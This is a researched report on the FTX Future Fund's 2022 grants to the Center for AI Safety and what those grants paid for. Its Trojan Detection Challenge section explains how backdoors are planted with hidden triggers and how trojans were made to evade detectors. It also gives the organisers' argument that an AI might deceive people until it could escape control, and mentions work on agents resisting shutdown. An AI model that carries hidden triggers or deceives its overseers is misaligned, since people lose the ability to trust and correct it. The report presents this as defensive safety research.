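# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 grants to the Center for AI Safety

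## How much the Future Fund gave, and through which channel

In 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic programme that made grants and investments meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety was one of its main funding areas. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, the same year. FTX money paid for prizes, competitions and other work that Hendrycks and CAIS ran, and may have paid for nearly everything CAIS did in its first months.

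Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supported effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He gave through the FTX Foundation, whose programme for the long term, the Future Fund, launched publicly in late February 2022. He ran FTX until it filed for bankruptcy that November. Prosecutors alleged that the money he had been giving away belonged to FTX's customers, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), so lawyers later took an interest in where it had gone.

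CAIS was at most two months old when it received the first transfers, which FTX's lawyers date to May 2022. It was formed that April, according to its first Form 990, the public financial return that US nonprofits file each year with the tax authority. Intellispect, a website that copies such returns line by line, lists five employees for that year. Hendrycks, the president, worked full time for $119,465. Zhang, the treasurer, and a third director, Rune Kvist, each worked five hours a week without pay.

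### How a regrant worked

The published grants for these projects came largely through regranting, in which people outside the fund chose what to support. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Leopold and Beckstead, 2022) offered part-time grantmakers budgets of typically $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. The fund had already invited a first cohort of 21. By early April it had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them.

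The Future Fund (2022) described the procedure in its first public update, in June. A regrantor with a budget recommended a person or project to the fund, whose staff screened the recommendation primarily for potential harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the surrounding community. This check was narrower than a full assessment of whether the work merited the money. Staff typically reviewed and approved a submission within 72 hours. In one case they took less than 24 hours so that a law student could choose biosecurity work over a pending offer from a law firm. Regrantors who spent their budgets well could get more. A separate group of "grant recommenders" had no budgets, but they had a shorter application form and received some deference from the staff.

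The fund also paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, and partly on whether it later backed projects they had started. Its staff were pleased with the results and estimated that about 80% of the money had gone to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. The fund kept its regrantors anonymous, and it is unknown who recommended the grants to Hendrycks's projects.

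Regranting accounted for the most grants of the fund's three channels, but not the most money. The other two channels were an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and grants that the staff found and decided on themselves. The June totals were as follows:

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
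| Open call | 69 | about $26–27 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million |
| All channels | 262 | about $132 million | 76 grants, $20 million |

The AI column adds up to $21 million because the fund rounded each figure. AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Most AI regrants were small, but nearly half of the AI regranting total was a single $5 million grant to Ought, a nonprofit that was building a research assistant on top of a language model.

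### The published grants

Four published grants, totaling $610,000, are linked to Hendrycks or CAIS. Three appear as examples in the June update. The fourth, $40,000 for competitions to produce public materials about AI risk, appears in the fund's public lists.

| Grant | Amount | Date | Stated purpose | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars Program | up to $490,000 | by mid-June 2022 | Nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students | Project named, payee not named |
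| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | by mid-June 2022 | Prizes for a competition at NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference | Project named, payee not named; probably CAIS |
| Adversarial robustness prizes | $30,000 | by mid-June 2022 | Three best-paper prizes at a workshop of ECCV, a computer vision conference | Project named, payee not named; probably the workshop's organisers |
| AI risk public materials competitions | $40,000 | 2022 | Competitions for materials that explain AI risk to the public | Unknown |

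The fund named a person or an organisation as the recipient of many other grants, but it named only the project for the three in its June update, so identifying the payee requires other evidence.

That evidence is strongest for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find hidden triggers that change how a neural network behaves. CAIS listed hosting the competition among its main 2022 activities in its Form 990, and the host is the natural recipient of prize money. It is still an inference that the money went to CAIS. CAIS reported no grants to individuals that year, so if it paid the prizes in 2022, it recorded them under another heading.

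The funding for the ECCV 2022 AROW workshop seems to have gone to the workshop rather than to CAIS. The workshop's organisers announced that the Future Fund's regranting programme had sponsored it and that the money covered three awards of $10,000 each. They described the sponsorship as the workshop's own. CAIS may have handled the payment, but nothing in the announcement suggests it.

The ML Safety Scholars course matters most because it accounts for four-fifths of the published sum. CAIS's two-paragraph account of its activities that year mentions a workshop, a competition and a fellowship, but not the course. After salaries, payroll costs, rent, travel, and office and professional fees, less than $300,000 of CAIS's 2022 expenses remains, which is too little to cover a course that used its full $490,000. The course may have cost much less than that maximum, part of its cost may be included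 in CAIS's wage bill, or another organisation may have held the money and paid the bills. CAIS's accounts don't show which.

### The $6.5 million

In a court motion seeking access to CAIS's records, lawyers for the bankrupt FTX said the company had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS between May and September 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported the amount, and Marquez's *FTX Ramps Up Restitution Efforts, Subpoenas AI Firm CAIS Over $6.5M Investment* (2023) reported the dates. The four published grants come to just over 9% of that amount. Even if all the grant money went to CAIS, the published grants leave about $5.9 million unexplained, and more if the money for the summer course or the ECCV prizes went elsewhere.

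This was a large sum for the Future Fund to give one AI grantee. It was more than the Ought grant and equal to about a third of everything the fund had committed to AI by mid-June.

Some of the money could date from after the June update. The period the lawyers gave runs until September, more than two months after the fund drew up its figures. Staff wrote in June that they were likely to make about $25 million more in grants soon, and regranting continued through the summer. CAIS also had further plans in those months, including a prize for new safety benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers score AI systems), which it cancelled after FTX collapsed. Later grants to CAIS are therefore possible, but none of this evidence identifies a specific one.

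The Future Fund's June figures include only one staff-led grant in AI, of about $5 million, and do not name the recipient. Staff left it out when they listed five of their largest staff-led grants, though it was more than twice the size of the smallest one listed, $2 million for the team that runs the LessWrong forum. A $5 million grant to CAIS in May or early June would match the start of the lawyers' window. Together with the four published grants, it would bring the total to about $5.6 million, leaving less than $1 million of the gap unexplained. The unnamed grant may have gone to CAIS, but only its size and timing point that way, and other AI safety organisations were also looking for money in the spring of 2022.

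The money may also have had a broader purpose than any competition, such as general support for CAIS's running costs and future plans. That would explain why a group of five people received millions when its known projects needed hundreds of thousands. One detail in CAIS's accounts fits this explanation, which is that it ended 2022 with most of the year's income unspent. This explanation is compatible with the other two, because a large grant for general support could have been the staff-led one or one made after June.

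Some of the $6.5 million may also have come from a part of FTX other than the Future Fund. The lawyers counted transfers of the bankrupt companies' funds, whichever part of FTX had approved them, and the Future Fund's update expressly left out "a range of other FTX Foundation activities". The Future Fund is still the most likely source, because a gift to an AI safety group was plainly within its remit.

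### What CAIS's accounts show

The lawyers' figure can be checked against CAIS's own Form 990 for 2022. The tax authority received the return in November 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile built from nonprofit filings. Cause IQ and Intellispect give the same headline numbers.

| Item, 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions and grants received | $6,658,500 |
| Total revenue | $6,660,060 |
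| Total expenses | $816,760 |
| Cash at year end | $5,896,229 |
| Total assets at year end | $5,943,414 |
| Pledges and grants still to come in | $0 |
| Total liabilities | $100,114 |

If CAIS recorded the $6.5 million as revenue that year, FTX supplied about 98% of its income, and all other donors together gave at most $158,500.

The return does not prove that this happened, because US public charities may withhold donors' names from the public copy. The balance sheet does rule out some alternatives. CAIS had no outstanding pledges at the end of the year, so its contributions were money received, not promises. It also had no deferred revenue, where it might have recorded a grant whose conditions it had not yet met. Revenue minus expenses, plus unpaid bills, minus $47,185 of prepaid costs, equals the cash in the bank to the dollar. Donors therefore paid CAIS about $6.66 million in 2022.

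Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, could have supplied most of the 2022 total. It awarded CAIS $5.16 million in November 2022, just as FTX was failing. That award and FTX's money add up to $11.66 million, so the total cannot include both in full. If it includes the Open Philanthropy award, only $1.5 million is left for all other donors. Most of FTX's money would then be missing from CAIS's books, and the 98% figure would be wrong.

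The payment date shows which of the two readings is right. Cause IQ's profile lists two gifts to CAIS, of $5,160,000 and $4,025,729, from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another profile drawn from tax filings, dates both to 2023. An award made in November could have been paid in the new year. If CAIS had counted the award as income when Open Philanthropy announced it, the unpaid amount would have appeared in its pledges at the end of December, but that line is zero.

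There is no obvious third candidate either. Grantable found nine grantmakers that reported gifts to CAIS, totaling $13.0 million, all from 2023 or 2024. Cause IQ also lists an undated $909,000 gift from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give. If CAIS received that gift in 2022, its income that year could not have included both the gift and the full $6.5 million, but most of the income would still have no known donor other than FTX.

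These profiles are copies, and a site can confuse the year of a payment with the year of a filing, so they are good evidence of when Good Ventures paid but not proof. Still, FTX very likely provided almost all of CAIS's income in 2022. The lawyers traced at least $6.5 million from FTX's accounts to CAIS that year, when CAIS took in $6.66 million in cash, and the only other funder known to have given on that scale seems to have paid later.

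The accounts also give some indication of what the money was for. Nonprofits separate money that a donor has limited to some purpose or period from money they may spend as they like. At the end of 2022, CAIS held $5,841,740 with donor restrictions and only $1,560 without. The first figure is exactly the year's contributions minus the year's expenses, so CAIS treated every dollar that donors gave it as restricted. This suggests that the money was not an entirely unrestricted gift. It could still have been general support in a looser sense, since a donor can restrict a grant to something as broad as AI safety research or the next two years of an organisation's work.

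CAIS had enough money to cover about seven years of expenses at its 2022 rate of spending, but that rate is based on only about nine months after its formation, and CAIS was about to grow. If the money it had received came from FTX, CAIS still had most of it when FTX went bankrupt.

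## What the prizes, competitions and course produced

When FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, participants had done most of their work. The summer course was over, and the Trojan Detection Challenge had closed a week earlier. But the organisers had yet to announce the challenge's winners, hold their workshop at NeurIPS or finish judging a contest for public writing. As a result, much of the prize money fell due after the bankruptcy filing.

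### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger, and then it gives the output that the attacker chose. For example, a road sign classifier might read signs correctly except when a certain small patch of pixels appears in the picture, and then report a speed limit. Attackers can plant a trojan by adding doctored examples to the training data, or by publishing a network that already contains one for others to download. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the trojan because only the attacker knows the trigger.

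The organisers' interest went beyond security. On the contest's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), they argued that a future AI system might deceive people until it had enough power to escape their control, and that trojans were the closest existing analogue. In both cases, an inspector has to find behaviour that the network does not show in tests, although someone plants a trojan deliberately, while such deception could arise in training without anyone intending it.

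Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues noted in their 2023 account of the contest, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, that recent detectors often scored above 90% on existing attacks, but that there was some evidence attackers could make trojans much harder to find. They therefore built evasive trojans for the contest. They made each trojaned network by adjusting a clean one rather than training from scratch, with a penalty for differing from other clean networks. The detection track used 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, which classified pictures of handwritten digits, common objects or traffic signs. Entrants got 1,000 of these, labelled as clean or trojaned, built a detector from them, and then scored networks whose labels the organisers kept secret. The rules barred entrants from training additional networks, because that would have favoured teams with more computing power.

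There were four tracks in the first round and one in the final:

| Track | Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | Detection score | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Target label prediction | Name the output that the trigger produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger synthesis | Find the trigger's position and shape | Overlap with the true trigger | 6.6% | 28.4% |
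| Evasive trojans | Build trojans that detectors miss | Highest detection score of three detectors (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round | Detect trojans built with an entrant's evasive method | Detection score | 60.3% | 100% |

The detection score (AUROC) is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50% and perfect sorting scores 100%. Overlap is the area the predicted and true triggers share, divided by the total area they cover together.

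The winning detector, from a team called Exness, fitted simple regression models to summary statistics of the parameters in each layer of a network. The organisers had not expected such a simple method to work so well, since a network has far more parameters than a picture has pixels. The result suggests that it is hard to plant a trojan without leaving traces in the parameters, which favours defenders.

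In the evasive track, entrants submitted 200 networks that classify digits, each with a trojan that worked more than 97% of the time. The scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing two of the three detectors below 50%, and a detector that is reliably wrong becomes useful if its answers are reversed. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winners still beat the baseline trojans after allowing for this. For the final round, they made 1,000 new networks with the method used by NJUST, the team that came second in the evasive track. Well-known published detectors scored between 49% and 60% on these networks, but two teams scored 100%, so a trojan that evades known detectors can still be easy to catch with a new one.

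These results come from small networks and favourable conditions. Someone checking a single downloaded model would not have 1,000 labelled examples of similar trojans to learn from. Most winners also used different methods for different kinds of network, and even the best team was far from locating triggers reliably.

Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made a total of 1,210 submissions. That agrees with CAIS's tax return, which Cause IQ summarises as over 1,200 submissions from 70 teams. Individual tracks had fewer participants. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), a page on the site that hosted both years' contests, lists 175 registered participants for the 2022 detection track and between 53 and 72 for each of the other three first-round tracks. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later European Space Agency contest, reports no more than 18 teams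 in the detection task and describes participation as very limited. The figure of 18 may count only teams on a final leaderboard.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) later used the contest's networks to test another detector that works directly on a network's parameters. The organisers also ran a 2023 edition on large language models, in which entrants had to work out the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that this edition had not produced a complete solution. How well detectors carry over to unfamiliar cases was still an open question in 2026. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme, includes experiments on how closely detectors were fitted to the programme's own contest and how well they find trojans that arise naturally.

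The Future Fund listed a $50,000 grant for the challenge's prizes, but the winners' money seems to have come from Open Philanthropy. Mazeika and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy for providing the prize fund, and the contest's website names it as the sponsor. Open Philanthropy lists a $1,433,000 grant to CAIS that mainly funded a fellowship for philosophers but also supported prizes for safety-related competitions at NeurIPS 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) dates that award to February 2023. The organisers had scheduled the announcement of the winners for 8 December, according to a notice on CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* forum. CAIS therefore very likely paid the prizes after FTX's collapse and with Open Philanthropy's money. It is not known whether the Future Fund's $50,000 had reached CAIS by then.

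Under the prize schedule, the best detection team would receive $10,000, the winner of each other first-round track $5,000 and the winner of the final $3,000. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* (2022) page, teams had to share their code and methods with the organisers to collect their prizes, and no prize money could go to Russia.

### Prizes for research papers

The NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop had a larger prize pool. The ML Safety Newsletter (2022) advertised $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that discussed how their research could reduce catastrophic or existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. Researchers could submit work on making models robust, monitoring them, aligning them with human values, or using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. The risk analysis went in an appendix,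 so researchers could compete for the second $50,000 without changing their research.

The workshop drew over 140 papers, according to CAIS's tax return. Oxford's Department of Computer Science reported in *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* that four of its members won an award at the workshop on 9 December. Their paper proposed penalties that discourage an AI agent from causing side effects while letting it finish its task.

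No published Future Fund grant mentions this workshop, and the newsletter names no sponsor for it. FTX money probably covered some of the organising costs, because CAIS hosted the event in a year when almost all its income seems to have come from FTX. The source of the prize money is less clear. CAIS later wrote that it had given awards for the risk analyses, and it probably paid them after FTX collapsed, since the workshop took place in December. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant may have covered these awards too, since its description refers to NeurIPS competitions in general.

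The three ECCV prizes were for work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. The Future Fund said the winning papers would be more relevant to long-term threats than most papers on the subject. The fund was clearly the sponsor of these prizes. ECCV took place in October, so the organisers could have chosen the winners before FTX failed, but it is not known when the winners received their money. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to CAIS also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness, which may have been the one at ECCV. If so, Open Philanthropy may have paid for prizes that the Future Fund had promised.

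### Contests for public writing

In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 each for explanations of AI safety topics. Entries had to make sense to someone who had never read a book or technical paper on the subject. They also had to draw on several existing sources, since CAIS did not want original research. CAIS judged entries as they came in and planned to continue until 31 December. In the comments on CAIS's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, one of the organisers explained that the test was roughly whether CAIS would want to use the piece for outreach.

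CAIS thanked the Future Fund's regranting programme for funding this contest. The fund's $40,000 grant was for "competitions" in the plural, so it may also have paid for an earlier contest for short arguments about the importance of AI safety. The earlier contest drew over 800 submissions, many taken from existing writing. Twenty-nine volunteers helped select the best, CAIS staff checked the facts, and CAIS published roughly the top tenth, whose authors were to share the prizes.

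The later contest seems to have continued after FTX's bankruptcy. Oliver Zhang, posting as Oliver Z, wrote in an undated comment that CAIS had been awarding prizes throughout and would publish the results in January, which suggests he was writing in late 2022. CAIS was still accepting entries then, so it probably paid some of the awards after November. The number of winners is unknown.

### The ML Safety Scholars course

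Of these projects, only the course aimed to train people. According to *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, it was meant to prepare undergraduates for empirical safety research. Students watched public machine learning lectures from universities such as MIT, then safety lectures that Hendrycks had produced. They also wrote programs, summarised research papers and attended weekly discussions. An optional final project extended the planned nine weeks to ten.

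Thomas Woodside, who managed the course for CAIS, reported in a retrospective that over 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The most common reasons for leaving were personal, family or health problems and wanting to spend time on other things. Many students had assumed that the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration. Women were much more likely to drop out than men. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which he attributed partly to rigid deadlines and the stipends. CAIS expelled at least two students who seemed to have enrolled only for the money.

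Graduates were positive about the course. In an anonymous survey, 44 of the 63 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. But the survey excluded dropouts, and it measured opinions at the end of a paid course, not later careers. Woodside planned a follow-up for the spring. He also estimated that students had spent about two weeks on safety instead of the intended three, because the deep learning part took longer than expected.

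Most graduates said they would not have taken the course without the stipend, but it mainly helped people who were already interested in the subject. Ninety percent had some previous contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and two-thirds had read a book on AI safety.

Woodside thanked the Future Fund's regranting programme for paying for the course. He reported that students received $4,500 each, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project, so stipends for the 63 graduates came to between $252,000 and $283,500. Teaching assistants' pay and any instalments to students who later dropped out would be extra. The grant of up to $490,000 would have covered full stipends for 100 students with $40,000 left over, so the course probably cost well below the maximum. The graduates' stipends would also fit within the part of CAIS's 2022 expenses that has no other obvious explanation. Because the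 course finished in the summer, CAIS probably paid most of the stipends before November.

### Whether prizes attracted new researchers

One of the main arguments for prizes was that they could buy useful work from people outside AI safety. The Center for AI Safety's benchmark prize offered $50,000 or more for a winning idea, and a commenter on the announcement thought that sums of this size might attract such work. The commenter wrote that earlier prizes had not led to much work from outside the community, but that they had generally been too small for anyone to expect it. A reader similarly complained that the public writing contest paid too little, because an excellent entry could take over 100 hours, which would make a $2,000 prize worth less than $20 an hour even to a winner.

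The Trojan Detection Challenge provides the best evidence on this question, but that evidence is mixed. The detection track was won by a team named after Exness, an online trading company, where one would not usually expect to find AI safety researchers. But the team that came second in both label prediction and trigger synthesis combined two detectors from the existing literature, as one would expect of specialists. Trojan detection was already an active field, with a US government contest running since 2019, so some entrants would probably have worked on it anyway.

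The Center for AI Safety tried to quantify this in a 2023 model of its own events. It measured the effects in units of roughly one year of work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness, adjusted for the importance of the topic and how soon the work would happen. For the challenge, the center assumed that scientists, professors and PhD students were already 50% likely to be working on trojans, and that taking part would shift 2% of their research towards the subject. It assumed that engineers, who made up a much larger share of entrants than at the workshop, would not change their research at all.

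On these assumptions, the challenge produced 26 research years for $65,000, and the NeurIPS workshop produced 360 for $110,000. The challenge still looked better value than hiring a very able scientist to study trojans for a year, which in the model produced 84 research years for $500,000. This is weak evidence that prizes work, because the 2% shift is an assumption. CAIS got such figures by asking people involved in the events what they believed.

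The same model is a reason to doubt that the prize money itself did much. When CAIS estimated the value of a workshop with $75,000 less in awards, the estimated benefit fell only from 360 research years to 250, so three-quarters of the prize money accounted for less than a third of the benefit. CAIS acknowledged that its method was not robust and recommended comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group.

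## What stopped when FTX collapsed, and who replaced the money

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote in an open letter that the fund would apparently be unable to honour many of its grant commitments, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Grantees who had been promised money but not yet paid needed another funder. Those who had been paid kept the money, at least until FTX's creditors tried to recover it.

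The fund's AI Worldview Prize also stopped. It had offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. After resigning as the fund's chief executive, Beckstead wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund was very unlikely to pay these prizes. He advised entrants to save their work and submit it to a similar contest that Open Philanthropy would hold in 2023.

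### The cancelled benchmark prize

CAIS's clearest loss was a prize for new benchmarks in machine learning (ML) safety. Researchers often work on whatever a popular benchmark measures, so a good one can draw effort to a neglected problem. CAIS thought that ML safety lacked good benchmarks, and in late October 2022 it offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea. It planned to award at least $100,000 in total, and up to $500,000 if the entries were good enough, according to its *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*.

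The prize covered the same four areas as the NeurIPS workshop: alignment, monitoring, robustness and safety applications, CAIS's term for using ML against wider risks. Entrants only had to submit a brief write-up arguing for a benchmark, with a concrete plan for building it. Tests could help the judges, but CAIS did not require a dataset or working code, so people without a computing budget could compete. The judges were Hendrycks and two other AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns. CAIS planned to accept entries until August 2023.

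The contest had been open for about two weeks when the Future Fund's staff resigned. A reader later asked in the comments whether it was still running, because the website was down. Another commenter replied that CAIS had cancelled it, and Oliver Zhang confirmed that the contest had lost its funding because of FTX's collapse.

CAIS had said the Future Fund's regranting programme supported the prize, but none of the four published grants matches it. So the fund seems to have promised CAIS at least one regrant missing from its public lists.

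It is less clear why CAIS had to cancel. It held $5.9 million in cash at the end of the year, and the contest would have paid at most $500,000. The most likely explanation is that the regrant had only been promised by November and was never paid. FTX's lawyers dated the last transfers to September, a month before CAIS announced the prize, and Zhang's comment that the contest was "no longer funded" is also consistent with this. But CAIS may have received the money and decided not to spend it, perhaps because donors had restricted its other funds or because it expected FTX's creditors to ask for repayment.

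The Autocast competition, which offered $625,000 for ML models that could forecast future events (*Forecasting Newsletter September 2022*, 2022), was also left in doubt. On 31 December 2022 an entrant, hrosspet (2022), asked in *Source of funding* whether FTX had funded CAIS, since this affected the risk of accepting an award. The organisers did not answer that question, but replied that they were waiting for Open Philanthropy to decide whether to fund the contest, and that CAIS would cover the $125,000 round itself if Open Philanthropy declined. This suggests that by January 2023 CAIS had money it was willing to spend on prizes.

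The uncertainty caused problems for people who had already started work. Autocast's first-round deadline moved from February to June 2023, and hrosspet (2022) complained in *Competition deadline changed?* that the organisers had not told participants. A second entrant called the change disrespectful. It is not known whether FTX money had been funding the prizes.

### SafeBench

CAIS revived the benchmark prize in March 2024 under the name SafeBench. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, funded it. CAIS kept the four categories and most of their wording, but widened the monitoring category to include detecting malicious use.

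| | Benchmark ideas prize | SafeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | Late October 2022 | 25 March 2024 |
| Closing date | August 2023 (planned) | 25 February 2025 |
| Funder | Future Fund regranting programme | Schmidt Sciences |
| Total prize money | $100,000 to $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Individual prizes | $50,000 to $100,000 | Three of $50,000 and five of $20,000 |
| Required entry | Brief write-up of an idea | Paper, or thorough write-up with source code |
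| Judges | Hendrycks, Christiano, Burns | Hendrycks, Zico Kolter, Mark Greaves, Bo Li |

SafeBench offered smaller prizes than the 2022 competition and required more work. Under the 2022 rules, a short description of an idea could have won $100,000, and every winner would have received at least $50,000. SafeBench's top prize for a finished benchmark was $50,000. Entrants also had to publish their code and data, unless the benchmark dealt with a dangerous capability and CAIS decided otherwise.

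A prize for ideas may reward proposals that nobody goes on to build, while a prize for finished benchmarks may reward work that researchers would have done anyway. SafeBench accepted existing papers if they had come out after the contest opened, so it is hard to tell how many entries the prize money prompted.

The new rules also required a benchmark to separate safety clearly from general capability. A more powerful model does better on many tests because it is better at most things, so developers can raise their scores without making anything safer. The judges considered how clearly each entry assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. Hendrycks was the only judge who had also served on the 2022 panel. Kolter and Li came from universities, and Greaves came from AI2050, a programme of the sponsor, Schmidt Sciences.

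The contest drew nearly 100 submissions. CAIS announced eight winners in April 2025, which the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, an issue of its newsletter, describes:

| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether language models can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether AI agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, with 97 tasks and over 600 security tests |
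| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How well different backdoor attacks work on language models |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether AI agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat a text model's safeguards also work on models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether inspectors can identify deceptive models from their internal workings alone, using 324 pairs of models |
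| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What models know about themselves and their situation, with over 13,000 questions |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether models can find and correct errors in biological laboratory protocols |

BackdoorLLM and Poser study hidden behaviour, which was also the concern behind the Trojan Detection Challenge. A high score on Cybench, CVE-Bench or BioLP-bench is a warning that a model has skills someone could misuse. The US and British AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had used Cybench to evaluate advanced models before it won the prize, so its adoption did not depend on winning.

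All eight SafeBench winners test language models or systems built on them. The original contest opened about a month before the release of ChatGPT and would probably have attracted different ideas. SafeBench restored the prize after 17 months, too late to draw the proposals that people might have made in 2022 and 2023.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy became CAIS's main known funder after FTX failed. In the twelve months from November 2022, it awarded CAIS four grants worth about $12.5 million, nearly twice the minimum that FTX's lawyers said FTX had sent CAIS.

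| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy Fellowship, a workshop and NeurIPS competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support, as an "exit grant" |

The timing of the first award suggests a rescue, but Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) does not mention FTX, and Open Philanthropy's staff could have been considering the grant for months. The February award replaced FTX money more directly, because it supported competition prizes of the kind the Future Fund had promised to pay for.

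The third award came five months after the first, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023). CAIS very likely still held most of the FTX money at the start of 2023. If so, Open Philanthropy's grants more than made up for what CAIS had lost, although CAIS could not be sure of keeping the FTX money.

Open Philanthropy then began to withdraw by giving CAIS an exit grant, a final payment that gives an organisation time to find other donors. The grant was almost $1.9 million, more than twice what CAIS had spent in 2022, and Open Philanthropy expected it to provide about a year of operational support. Open Philanthropy did not say in its description of the grant why it was ending its support. By the time SafeBench opened five months later, CAIS had found at least one other large funder, Schmidt Sciences.

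### What CAIS did in 2023

CAIS's work expanded greatly as the new money arrived. In February 2023 it began offering safety researchers free use of a computing cluster, because many academics could not afford to run large AI models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page, the cluster had 256 A100s, processors that companies use to train and run such models. At an assumed price of $1 per processor per hour, running all of them for a year would cost about $2.2 million. It is not known which donor paid for the cluster.

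By November the cluster had about 200 users on 63 projects, who had produced 32 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's review of the year (2023). One paper showed that language models that learn a fact as "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. Of the laboratories that answered a CAIS survey, 70% said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the rest said it had sped up their work significantly. The respondents were receiving a free service and had reason to want it to continue, so their answers probably overstate the cluster's effect.

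The Philosophy Fellowship's funder is clearer, since Open Philanthropy's February grant was mainly for it. CAIS had announced the fellowship in 2022 for philosophy PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, offering each fellow $60,000 plus student fees and help with housing (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*). About a dozen philosophers took part, so the $60,000 payments would have totaled roughly $720,000, half of the Open Philanthropy grant.

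CAIS counted 21 papers from the seven-month programme. Elliott Thornley wrote about the difficulty of designing an AI agent that will let people switch it off, and J. Dmitri Gallow examined the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini offered a reason for less alarm, arguing that agents built on language models reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. The fellows also started a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*, listed on the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page. The issue received over 30 papers, which is some evidence that the subject interested philosophers CAIS was not paying.

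CAIS's competitions and teaching continued after the loss of the Future Fund, and some of this work grew. CAIS helped host the 2023 trojan contest, which drew over 125 teams and 3,400 submissions, nearly three times as many submissions as the year before. It also taught an introductory ML safety course online to about 100 people in two groups.

CAIS also became much more prominent in public debate. Its 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI made the front page of *The New York Times* and drew a response from Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. CAIS advised the British government's AI task force before an international summit on AI safety.

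Nick Beckstead later worked as CAIS's policy lead. He had joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, before he ran the Future Fund, so he had worked for both of CAIS's largest early funders. There is no evidence that his job at CAIS was connected with either funder's grants.

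## The FTX estate's attempt to trace and recover the money

CAIS still had unspent FTX money, which made it an obvious target for the FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under court-supervised management). By August 2023, the estate's lawyers were asking CAIS to account for the payments.

### How an estate can recover a gift

When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors share what is left. Gifts the company made shortly before it failed leave them less to share, so US law lets the estate reclaim some of those gifts through a clawback. Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code (11 U.S.C. 548) covers payments that a company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. The FTX companies filed on 11 and 14 November 2022, according to Marquez, so every payment between May and September 2022 falls well within that period.

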